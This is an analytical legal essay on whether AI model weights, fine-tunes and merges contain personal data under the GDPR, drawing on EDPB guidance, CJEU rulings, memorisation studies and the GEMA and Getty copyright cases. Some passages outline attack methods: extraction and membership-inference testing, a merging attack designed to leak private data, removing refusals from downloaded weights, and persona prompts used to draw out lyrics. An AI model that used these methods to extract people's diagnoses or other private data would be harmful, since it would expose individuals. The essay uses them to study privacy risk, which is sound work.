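The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, says that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, which include its weights, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. Information can also relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This contradicts Hamburg's central claim, but the opinion doesn't classify every model as personal data.

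Some models can never be anonymous, because their makers built them to provide data about people in the training set. One of the EDPB's examples is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to mimic it. The clinic's model isn't of this kind, since the clinic wanted well-drafted letters and not facts about old patients. For models like that, authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

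1. that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, including by statistical methods; and
2. that someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify individuals from the model. They must also take into account people who obtain the model without the controller intending it.

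The EDPB's test for anonymity is hard for open-weight models to meet. A filter that blocks names in a chatbot's answers may reduce the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but it doesn't reduce the likelihood of extracting the data directly from the model, and anyone with the file can run the model without the filter. The EDPB also contrasts an internal model, which only employees can use, with a public one open to "an unknown number of people with an unknown range of methods". Authorities may expect different levels of testing in the two cases.

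To support a claim that a model is anonymous, a controller can show that it removed personal data from the training texts or used differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single person's records have much influence on the result. It can also test the finished model, for example by trying to make it repeat training text or by trying to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set (membership inference). But passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. If the documentation doesn't allow an authority to confirm that the measures worked, the authority may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

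The opinion disappointed people who wanted a clear rule. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, counted "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times, and expected national authorities to diverge as a result. Stalla-Bourdillon and Rossi (2025) are more sympathetic in *A critical assessment of EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. They argue that the EDPB "had no choice but to reject" Hamburg's first thesis, which is that merely storing a model never amounts to processing personal data. They call that thesis unfounded. They also think the opinion is balanced, because it leaves room for low-risk uses of the leading base models and for developers to anonymise a model that they trained unlawfully.

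They seem right to reject the word "never", because one model that readily gives out a patient's diagnosis is enough to refute a universal claim. But that doesn't show that the clinic's model, or the merge, does the same.

### Personal data for one holder but not for another

The test covers means reasonably likely to be used, but doesn't specify who must have them. The CJEU addressed this in *Breyer* (2016), a German case about websites that recorded their visitors' IP addresses. Only the visitors' internet providers could connect an address to a name. The Court held that the addresses could still be personal data for the website operator, because it had legal ways to get the missing information. But a means doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant. Hamburg relies on this part of the ruling.

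The most important later case is the CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code instead of a name, and kept the key to the codes. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, argued that coded comments are personal data for anyone who holds them, as long as a key exists.

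The CJEU rejected that argument. The same comments could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte couldn't undo the coding or identify the writers in another way, such as by cross-checking other sources. The SRB still had to tell people who would receive their comments, because that duty applied when it collected them, and it knew then who the writers were. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the Court interprets those rules and the GDPR in the same way.

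This relative approach may not help a merge operator who has never met a patient, because Deloitte's position depended on a key that somebody else kept, and a published model has no such withheld key. Anyone who downloads the clinic's weights has everything the model can reveal, and needs at most a name to start with.

The ruling also limits how far a holder can rely on its own inability to identify people. Data that is impersonal in itself can become personal, both for the recipients and indirectly for the holder, when the holder makes it available to people who can identify someone from it. Under the CJEU's low threshold, coded data that somebody passes on counts as personal data for the transfer and for the recipients' later processing if "it cannot be ruled out" that the recipients have reasonable means of identification. That possibility is hard to rule out when an uploader makes a file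 available to everyone.

### How the 2026 draft guidelines assess anonymity

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted on 7 July for public consultation, turn these rulings into a method. An organisation must first determine from whose perspective the data should be anonymous. If a hospital sends an independent research institute extracts that don't identify patients by themselves, the institute's perspective counts. If a company hires an agency to analyse customer records on its behalf, the company's perspective applies to both. If anyone who receives the data may use it independently, the assessment generally has to cover everyone who will have access.

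The draft also weakens the arguments about effort and illegality on which Hamburg relied:

- **Cost.** Time and money don't generally rule out the techniques known today, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make them cheaper still. Someone who lacks the skill can hire a person who has it.
- **Illegality.** People generally obey the law, but a ban doesn't count for much if there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will ignore it, for instance because they have done so in comparable situations.
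- **Contracts.** A contractual ban isn't a ban by law and can only supplement technical protection. A licence clause against extracting personal data would therefore not make the clinic's weights anonymous.
- **Motive.** The EDPB warns against relying on anyone's lack of interest in identifying people, since motives change and identification can happen by accident.

The organisation then applies three criteria. "No Record Isolation" means that the data contains no unique combination of details about one individual. "No Linkage" means that nobody can match a record to information about the same individual held elsewhere. "No Inference" means that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the organisation must then investigate whether the failure lets anyone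 single out a person.

The first two criteria suit tables of records better than weights. The 2024 opinion already noted that models usually contain no records that anyone could isolate or link directly, so the third criterion matters most. Under it, the draft expressly discusses AI models and describes them as data aggregated to represent correlations between elements of the original information. This is close to Hamburg's description, but the EDPB draws a different conclusion from it. Someone can prompt a model with what they already know about a person and get new information, and if that information is specific and meaningful, the model fails the third criterion.

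An inference is specific if it concerns a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must depend on the data being tested rather than on general knowledge. Suppose the clinic's model outputs the statement that a drug often damages the kidneys, and a user concludes that a neighbour who takes the drug may have kidney trouble. This conclusion is about an identified person, but it rests on general medical knowledge, so it doesn't make the weights personal data. It would if the model gave the neighbour's actual diagnosis because a letter about the neighbour was in the training data.

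The EDPB proposes a comparison to tell the two apart. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without one person's records, and A the process that turns the data into the finished product. If someone can draw the inference from A(D) but not from A(D′), the inference depends on that person's records. For the clinic, A is fine-tuning. The clinic could fine-tune one model on all the letters and another on all except those about one patient, then ask both the same questions. If only the first model gives that patient's diagnosis, the diagnosis came from the patient's letters.

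The clinic could feasibly run this comparison for a sample of patients. A base developer could hardly retrain a large model for each person mentioned on the web, and the merge operator can't run the comparison alone because it doesn't have the letters. An organisation that can neither run the comparison nor trace the inference can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough to draw the inference. That might work for an inference that the patient is probably over 60, but it is unlikely to work for an inference that the patient has a rare disease.

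The draft leaves one good argument for anonymity. The EDPB describes a dataset from which someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation. The method is reliable for only one employee, and nobody can tell which one except by guessing, so the third criterion isn't violated. The same could be true of a model that supplies a diagnosis for any name and usually makes it up, because a stranger who received a true diagnosis couldn't distinguish it from the false ones. In this form, Hamburg's point about needing the training data to check results still holds.

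The argument fails if the model's certainty is noticeably higher for memorised facts than for invented ones, or if the person asking knows enough about the patient to recognise a correct answer. Extraction experiments give some idea of how often that happens. If even one person in a dataset remains identifiable, the organisation must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the anonymous part separately. Nobody can separate one patient's share of 8 billion weights, so a single successful extraction is enough for the whole model to be treated as containing personal data.

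### Weights that anyone can download

Most of these rulings and examples involve a known recipient, such as Deloitte or a research institute. The closest precedent for a public release is the CJEU's *OC v Commission* (2024), which concerned a press release. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, announced that it had uncovered a fraud involving a Greek scientist. OLAF didn't name her, but it disclosed her sex, nationality, profession and the approximate size of her research grant (€1.1 million), described her as young and mentioned that her father worked at the same university. A German journalist worked out who she was and named her on Twitter. She sued the Commission for compensation.

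The lower EU court thought the press release contained no personal data because an average reader couldn't have identified the woman it described, and the journalist who identified her was a specialist with outside knowledge. The CJEU disagreed. An investigating authority's press release is meant for journalists in particular, so the lower court couldn't set them apart from the average reader. The funding agency's website described some 70 projects based in Greece, and looking through them and running a few more searches would not take disproportionate effort. Colleagues in her field could also have recognised her. She didn't have to prove that any of them had, because the law only requires that a person be identifiable. When the case went back, the lower court awarded her compensation, according to eucrim's *General Court Orders Compensation for Damage Caused by OLAF Press Release*.

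The EDPB uses this case as the first example in its draft and concludes that the assessment had to consider at least the investigative journalists' perspective. The same reasoning suggests that open weights should be assessed from the perspective of the most capable person reasonably likely to download the file. Neither the Court nor the EDPB has said this about weights, but there are good grounds for the inference. The clinic published its model on a site for people who build and study models, so technically skilled readers are its natural audience, as journalists were OLAF's. Without breaking into anything, they can ask the model any number of questions, see the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and compare its weights with those of the base model.

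Someone's ability to extract personal data from a model depends on what they already know about the individual as well as on their technical skill. The EDPB's list of people who may be relevant includes partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours as well as cybercriminals and unethical companies. People close to an individual often know a great deal about them but have little access to the data, and publishing the weights gives them access. A patient's colleague who knows the patient's name, approximate age and the month a long sick leave began already has most of the information needed for a good prompt, and may recognise the right answer.

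The inference has limits. For data to count as anonymous, the likelihood of identification doesn't have to be zero, and organisations needn't consider every possible attacker in every case. In *OC v Commission*, the CJEU said that a journalist's success in naming someone doesn't by itself make the information personal data. By the same reasoning, one well-funded laboratory's success in extracting a letter wouldn't by itself make the clinic's model personal data. Readers of the press release also knew there was a particular scientist to look for, whereas a file of weights doesn't list the patients whose letters were used in training. The lack of a list would hinder a stranger much more than it would the colleague.

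A patient who wants to prove that weights are personal data also needs to show more than that someone could extract information from them. The EDPB offers organisations a simplified assessment that ignores differences in people's resources. An organisation may use it to conclude that data is anonymous, but third parties can't use it as definitive proof that data is personal. For that they need the full assessment, which considers what each party could do. The two assessments differ little when the weights are public, though, because everyone has access to them.

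Whether weights are personal data can also change after publication. Identification generally becomes easier as techniques improve and more information becomes available, so anonymous data can become personal again. The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. In one of its examples, a media company discovers that hackers could combine files from its poorly protected servers with the data it wants to share, so it decides to improve its security and test again. The clinic can take similar steps only before it uploads the model, because a better extraction method found later would work on every copy already downloaded.

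### Whether a merge can be anonymous when its parent isn't

The merged model needs its own assessment because its weights differ from the clinic's. With λ at 0.5, it retains half of the clinic's changes. That may or may not be enough to reproduce a letter, but in the running example it was evidently enough to reproduce one diagnosis. A different merge, with a lower λ or with five other parents, might retain the clinic's medical style but no information about any patient. Under the EDPB's approach, such a merge could be anonymous even if the clinic's own upload is not.

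If the merge were anonymous, the operator could publish it freely but would still have to justify making it. The operator would first have had to download and process weights that contained personal data. The EDPB treats anonymisation as a form of processing, which requires a legal basis and, for health data, one of the GDPR's special exemptions as well. The operator would also need evidence that the merge was anonymous. Lowering λ without testing the result would not provide that evidence, and an operator that had never seen the letters would not know which names to test.

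The app company is in a slightly better position than the operator because it doesn't pass the weights on. It could argue that the merged model is anonymous from its own perspective, as the comments might have been from Deloitte's. But it runs the model every day and can enter the same prompts as its users. Once the app has given a stranger a patient's name, the company can hardly claim that it has no reasonable means of extracting that name from the weights.

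### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may change some of these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission wanted to add a version of the relative approach to the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the position that EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026. They would keep the existing definition, add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data and include a rule on residual sensitive data. The amendments can become law only if the European Parliament and the Council agree on a common text.

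If the definition stays as it is, the status of weights will continue to depend on the CJEU's rulings and the EDPB's final guidelines. Article 25a would be more relevant to datasets like the SRB's coded comments than to a model, which has no separate key. The rule on residual sensitive data could matter more for the base developer than for the clinic, which chose its patients' letters on purpose. A developer that tried to filter medical details out of billions of web pages and missed some has residual sensitive data in the ordinary sense of the term.

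## What extraction tests and copyright rulings show about the contents of weights

Under the EDPB's test, a model's status depends on how likely it is that someone can extract information about a person from it. Researchers have measured this, first with published texts and more recently with medical records. In copyright cases, courts in Munich and London have considered the closely related question of whether weights contain copies of songs and photographs.

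### What the two main tests measure

An extraction test is an attempt to make a model produce text from its training data. Usually, the tester gives the model the beginning of a passage used in training and checks whether it continues with the right words. A membership-inference test is meant only to determine whether a certain text was in the training data. The tester must already have the text, and uses the model to calculate a score for it, such as how predictable its wording is to the model. The tester then compares the score with a threshold, as *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) explains.

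Extraction can therefore tell a stranger something new, while membership inference only indicates whether a particular text was in the training data. Confirming that a letter was used in training can still harm the person it describes, because it reveals that they were a patient at the clinic. But the tester needs the letter or a good guess at its wording, and someone who has the letter already knows the diagnosis.

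Memorisation is broader than either test. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a text as memorised if a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it can be reconstructed from the model by any means. In extraction, a user deliberately gets the model to produce the text. Regurgitation is when the model produces the text whatever the user intended, as happened when the stranger asked the app an ordinary question.

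### Whole books in open-weight models

The most useful figures for open-weight models come from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, who tested 14 models on 200 books. Earlier extraction tests mostly gave a yes or a no for each passage. But a model normally chooses each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Cooper and colleagues instead calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of a book, would produce exactly the next 50:

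p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given everything before it. The product shrinks quickly, so even if the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, p is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, and they repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book.

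Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were striking exceptions. The columns on the right show how much of a book lies in passages that the model would complete word for word with at least the stated probability:

| Model | Book | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
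| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Prompted with only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the entire book. But on average it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn from Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train it. A patient could learn almost nothing from that average about whether a model had memorised their own letter.

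To rule out luck, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test where memorisation was impossible or very unlikely. They tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the models, and tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on books from Books3. Only boilerplate and popular quotations passed the threshold. For instance, Phi 4 completed lines from the King James Bible that one of the books quotes, presumably because those lines appeared elsewhere in its training data.

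High probabilities for long passages are therefore good evidence that the text is in the weights, but they don't show which source it came from. Before blaming the clinic for the leaked diagnosis, an investigator would have to test the base model with the same prompts.

### Fine-tunes and adapters

Tests on a bestseller, which many web pages quote, are a poor guide to whether a model memorizes a private letter that appears in one fine-tuning dataset. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, an older open-weight model, on scientific papers too recent to be in its original training data. They then had each fine-tuned model generate 1,000 texts from an almost empty prompt, and used plagiarism software to compare these texts with the papers.

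Fully fine-tuned models copied and paraphrased more as their size increased and as each paper appeared more often in the data. With 20 repeats, the smallest model's paraphrase rate exceeded 50%. With LoRA adapters, rates stayed close to zero at every model size and number of repeats. Further tests, including some on Llama 3 models, also favoured adapters.

An earlier study by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which relied partly on membership inference, found that retraining only the last part of a model led to the most memorisation, well ahead of full fine-tuning. In Wang and Li's experiments, retraining only the last layers led to hardly any. Wang and Li point out that membership inference misses much of what a model has memorised, so which method appears safer depends on the test used.

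Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the clinic's fine-tune in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on medical questions and answers, mixed with records from a collection of 1,304 records about 296 patients. A random 30% of the records appeared ten times each. The researchers then gave the models between 10 and 500 tokens from a record and checked whether they produced the next 50.

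Before fine-tuning, the models completed fewer than 0.06% of the test passages exactly. Full fine-tuning raised the rate sharply, especially for repeated records and long prompts. Adapters reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten with almost no loss of accuracy, though the reduction was much smaller for one Mistral model than for a Llama model of the same size. Some memorisation remained, and when one party trained on all the data together, even the lowest score was more than ten times the score before fine-tuning.

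If the clinic adjusted all the weights, it chose the riskier method. The effect of repetition also suggests that some patients are more exposed than others. Someone with a long illness may appear in thirty letters, each with the same name, diagnosis and medicines, while someone who came once for a sprained ankle appears in only one.

### What a merge does to memorised text

Bossy and colleagues also come closest to measuring the effect of merging. In their main experiment, they divided the medical records among three participants, who each trained a copy of the model on their own data without sharing it. After each round of training, the system averaged their weights and every participant continued from the average. After five rounds, the averaged model could still reproduce some of the records, at rates the researchers called "alarmingly high" with full fine-tuning. Averaging one contributor's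 weights with other people's therefore doesn't reliably remove what that contributor's model has memorised.

An ordinary merge may dilute more than the experiment did, because the operator averages only once and the clinic has no chance to retrain on its records afterward. In the experiment, participants trained on their own records again after each of the first four averages, which could restore what the averaging had weakened.

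Dilution also reduces the chance of extracting a long text much more than that of extracting a short one, as the formula for p shows. Suppose the clinic's model gives each token of a memorised letter a 99% chance, and merging lowers this to 90%. The probability of 50 correct tokens in a row falls from 61% to 0.5%. But the probability of a five-token diagnosis falls only from 95% to 59%, so the merged model would still give it more often than not. These figures are invented, and a real merge would affect some tokens more than others, but they suggest that an operator could test a merge with the standard 50-token passages, find almost nothing and still publish a model that reveals patients' diagnoses.

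Merging can also expose memorised data that a parent model usually withheld, for example by weakening its trained refusals. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* and *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (2025) describe a deliberate attack, in which a contributor prepares a model so that merging it with someone else's exposes private data. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* assumes that the attacker sees only the merged model's answers through a web page. If the hobbyist had made the companion adapter for this purpose, the hobbyist could hardly claim to have made no decision about the letters.

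### What a failed extraction can't prove

The adapter results show that extraction depends heavily on the prompt. Wang and Li found practically no copying when they prompted their models with almost nothing, while Bossy and colleagues found some when they supplied the beginning of an actual record. The two teams used different models and data, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference. But Cooper and colleagues, working with a single model, could extract more passages of the same book when they lengthened the opening from 25 to 800 tokens.

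The choice of texts can matter even more. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the authors' expert in *Kadrey v Meta*, a US copyright case about Llama, could not get any model to produce more than fifty words and punctuation marks from their books. That is compatible with the *Harry Potter* result. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, a book by the lead claimant, Richard Kadrey. A clinic that tests fifty patients' letters and extracts none has learned something about the other patients' letters, but it can't rule out that the model has memorised one of them.

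Exact matching also misses reworded text. If a model changes "was diagnosed with" to "suffers from", a word-for-word test finds no match, even though the output reveals just as much. Cooper and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. They tested models that simply continue a text, whereas a developer may have trained a chatbot to refuse to do so. A negative result from a chatbot may therefore reflect its refusals, which anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove.

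Negative tests still have some value. If a clinic has tried long, accurate openings for every patient, accepted paraphrases as hits and still found nothing, the risk is much lower than if it had never tested.

### Munich: the lyrics are in the weights

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its staff turned off ChatGPT's web search, so that any lyrics had to come from the model, and asked simple questions such as what the chorus of a certain song was. For some tests they used a customised version of the chatbot told to act as an expert who knew all lyrics. The legal blog TechnoLlama mentions matches of only 25 consecutive words from one song, just over 70 from another and as few as 15 from others, some mixed with invented lines.

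Munich Regional Court I found this sufficient on 11 November 2025, when it held that the models themselves contained reproductions of the lyrics, in addition to those in the chatbot's answers. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the songs, and the court thought the matching passages were too long and complex to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that its models only reflect patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court replied that it didn't matter how memorisation works in detail, because the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model and thus embodied in it", in Taylor Wessing's translation. The court also considered it irrelevant that the model represents the lyrics as probabilities, because EU copyright law covers reproduction in any form, including one that people can perceive only with technical help.

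EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. The court accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes to assemble its training data, but held that it doesn't cover lyrics that remain in the finished model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine songs, disclose how it had used them and pay damages. The judgment wasn't final, and Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, thought an appeal very likely.

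The same chamber extended its reasoning on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes a music generator. Suno objected that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court considered this irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six compositions. Conventus Law, a legal news site, reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG, which scatters an image's information, and to an MP3, which discards details people can't hear. The model therefore didn't need to contain an exact copy. This judgment is also open to appeal.

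Critics think the court has stretched the concept of copying. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, argues that the court mistook a by-product of training for the reproduction of works. TechnoLlama accepts that OpenAI's models reproduced some lyrics but dislikes describing the lyrics as stored in the models, and would look for infringement in the outputs.

### London: no evidence of a copy

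A week before the first Munich judgment, the English High Court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial, partly because it couldn't prove that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country.

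Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of a protected work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion never had. She accepted expert evidence that the model learns statistical patterns, and that 3.44 gigabytes of weights could not store all the images in a training collection of about 220 terabytes. *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes her conclusion that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

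The two courts disagree less than the outcomes suggest. Smith accepted that image models can memorise, for example when a watermark appears very often in the training data. But she had no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's works, and Getty hadn't alleged it. GEMA alleged memorisation and produced the outputs as evidence. The comparison of file sizes shows that the model can't hold all its training data, but it doesn't rule out memorisation of a single photograph or a single patient's diagnosis, which takes up very little room.

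Getty obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns whether a model can be an "infringing copy" even if it has never contained a copy of anything. Popple and Acton of Taylor Wessing explain that the appeal won't settle whether Stable Diffusion stores copies, because Getty didn't argue at trial that it does.

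### What the EU's highest court may leave open

The Munich court saw no need to refer its first case to the CJEU, partly because a Hungarian case already pending there seemed likely to clarify the law. In that case, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' queries. Two of the four questions the Hungarian court referred to the CJEU concern training.

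The CJEU may not answer them. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, Szpunar advised the Court to reject both questions as hypothetical because nothing indicated that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He discussed training anyway, including the status of the trained model, but warned that some of his views on these hypothetical matters were provisional. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he thought the exception for text and data mining usually covers training, provided the developer had lawful access to the works. If the judges follow the opinion, they will rule on chatbots that look up news articles and leave the contents of weights for a later case.

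### From song lyrics to diagnoses

The Munich judgments help the patient on one point. The court rejected OpenAI and Suno's argument that weights hold only learned patterns, which is much the same as the Hamburg data protection commissioner's. If weights can contain a melody even though nobody can say where it is, they can also contain a diagnosis. The critics' objections also have less force in data protection law. The GDPR applies to information about people whether or not anyone has copied a work, and the EDPB considers it irrelevant whether the developer meant the model to retain that information.

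The two laws protect different things, however. Copyright protects the way an author has expressed something, so a reproduction must contain a recognisable part of a work. Personal data needs no particular wording, but it must relate to an identifiable person:

| What someone can get out of the weights | Reproduction of a work? | Personal data? |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter of a novel about invented people | Yes, on the Munich court's reasoning | No |
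| A doctor's letter about a named patient, word for word | Only if the letter is original enough for copyright | Yes |
| The patient's name and diagnosis, in any wording | No | Yes |
| The usual dose of a medicine | No | No |

A court could therefore find that the merged model contains personal data but no copy of any letter. For the same reason, the Getty judgment would be little help to a merge operator before a data protection authority, even apart from the fact that it was decided under English law.

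Copyright law and the GDPR may also differ on how easy retrieval has to be. Lemley and Cooper (*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, 2026) expect US courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though the courts have yet to decide the point. The EDPB's standard is stricter on developers, because a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant. But under the GDPR, it also matters whether someone can link the information to a person, which makes repeated attempts less informative than in copyright. GEMA entered some prompts into Suno up to 176 times before it got a match, which it recognised because it knew the song. A stranger who got 176 different diagnoses from the app would have no known answer to compare them with.

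Proof is harder for the patient than it was for GEMA. The Munich court could rule out coincidence because the matching text was long, but a diagnosis may be only two words. If the app's output is that a named person has diabetes, that could easily be a guess. A rare disease along with the right hospital and month of admission would be much more convincing. Because the weights are open, the patient's expert can also put the same question to the base model and the clinic's version. If only the clinic's version repeatedly answers correctly, the letters are the most likely source.

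## Whether unlawful training of a base model affects the models built on it

If weights can hold a patient's diagnosis, it matters whether the clinic was allowed to train on the letters. It quite likely wasn't, because it collected them to treat people and the GDPR gives health data special protection. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that it had told technology companies not to train on such data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". If the clinic's training was unlawful, the merge operator's and the app company's use of the weights may be unlawful too, even though they had no part in the clinic's decision. The clinic could face the same problem if the base developer had no legal basis for training on web text.

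### The EDPB's three scenarios

The EDPB addressed this question in the last part of its Opinion 28/2024. It considered only training that lacked a legal basis, not other breaches such as failing to inform people.

| Who uses the model after the unlawful training | In the running example | Effect on the later use |
|---|---|---|
| The same controller, and the model still contains personal data | The clinic drafts new letters with its own model | Authorities decide case by case, and an order to delete the data would also stop this use |
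| Another controller, and the model still contains personal data | The merge operator or the app company uses the clinic's weights | The breach doesn't carry over automatically, but authorities ask whether the new user properly checked the model's origin |
| Anyone, after the developer has made the model anonymous | Somebody uses a version that reveals nothing about any patient | None |

The result for anonymous models favours developers. A developer who trains a model unlawfully and then removes all trace of the individuals in the training data can still use the model, although an authority can penalise the training. The developer must prove that the model is anonymous, which is difficult when anyone can download the weights.

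The middle row matters most for composite models. Every controller must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so the app company can't simply refer an authority to the clinic. The EDPB expects whoever adopts a model to consider where the training data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough if the new use poses more risk to the people in the training data. Adopters who rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires them to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, must also take the unlawful training into account.

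The EDPB had in mind a company that deploys a model, whereas the merge operator publishes one. But the duty to show lawfulness applies to all controllers, and publishing a file that nobody can withdraw is at least as risky as deploying it.

The merge operator has a more direct problem with the letters. The GDPR bans processing health data unless an exemption applies, and the operator needs its own exemption even if the clinic had one. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU applied the ban to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means after someone complains. In its 2026 draft on web scraping, the EDPB thinks this reasoning can help a developer who collects health data incidentally despite taking precautions. A base developer might qualify, but the merge operator picked the clinic's model because of its medical training, so it would struggle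 to call the health data incidental, even if it wanted only the style of the letters.

### What a merge operator could check

Lawyers who advise companies assume that there will be documents to read. Bristows' *EDPB Opinion published* predicts that deployers will "lean heavily on developer documentation" while keeping their own duty to investigate. The legal blog Data Protection Report recommends a written assessment and safeguards such as blocking personal data in a model's answers. A merge operator may have nothing to read except a username and two lines of description. Applied to a merge, the EDPB's criteria suggest roughly these steps:

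1. Trace each parent model back to its base and note any gaps.
2. Find out what data each fine-tune uploader used, by reading the model's page or asking.
3. Search for decisions, judgments and reported data breaches that involve the named developers.
4. Prompt each parent and the merge for personal details.
5. Leave out any parent whose origin remains doubtful, and keep a record of the reasons.

For an adapter trained on invented conversations, these steps might take ten minutes. For the clinic's model, the second step should be enough. If the page says the clinic used its patients' letters, the operator knows enough to stop until the clinic has explained its legal basis. The fourth step is less reliable because the operator doesn't know which names to try.

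If an authority later rules that the clinic trained its model unlawfully, that decision binds the clinic and doesn't by itself make the merge unlawful. But once the operator knows of the decision, it can hardly justify continuing to publish the merge unless it can show that no patient's data remains in it after the averaging. A ruling against the base developer would have much wider effects, because it would raise the same question about every fine-tune and merge of that model. National law may be stricter. The EDPB cites an Italian rule that data processed in breach of data protection law cannot be used, but doesn't explain how the rule would apply to weights.

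A search turns up few rulings so far. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), only one European authority reached a final decision on GDPR breaches from the period when generative AI first became available to the public. A Rome court annulled that decision, Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged breaches. The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI breached the GDPR.

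### Should adopters have to check at all?

Without a duty to check, a developer could launder an unlawful model by giving it away. The clinic would be in breach, but everyone who downloaded its weights could use them freely, even people who knew where they came from. If the duty leads careful companies to refuse models of unknown origin, developers who want their models used will also have a reason to train lawfully and keep records. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* warns that deployers can face enforcement action for failing to assess third-party models.

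The opposing argument is that nobody can carry out the check on a large base model. In its web-scraping draft, the EDPB accepts that an organisation which obtains scraped data may be unable to tell whose data it has, but says it must still demonstrate compliance. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticises these duties as written for a controller who knows what it holds. In practice, it argues, the organisation can only produce "a defensible record of diligence". The criticism concerns scraping, but it applies even more to downloaded weights, which can't be searched the way a dataset can. If users had to prove that every page of a model's training text was lawful, almost nobody could reuse a large model.

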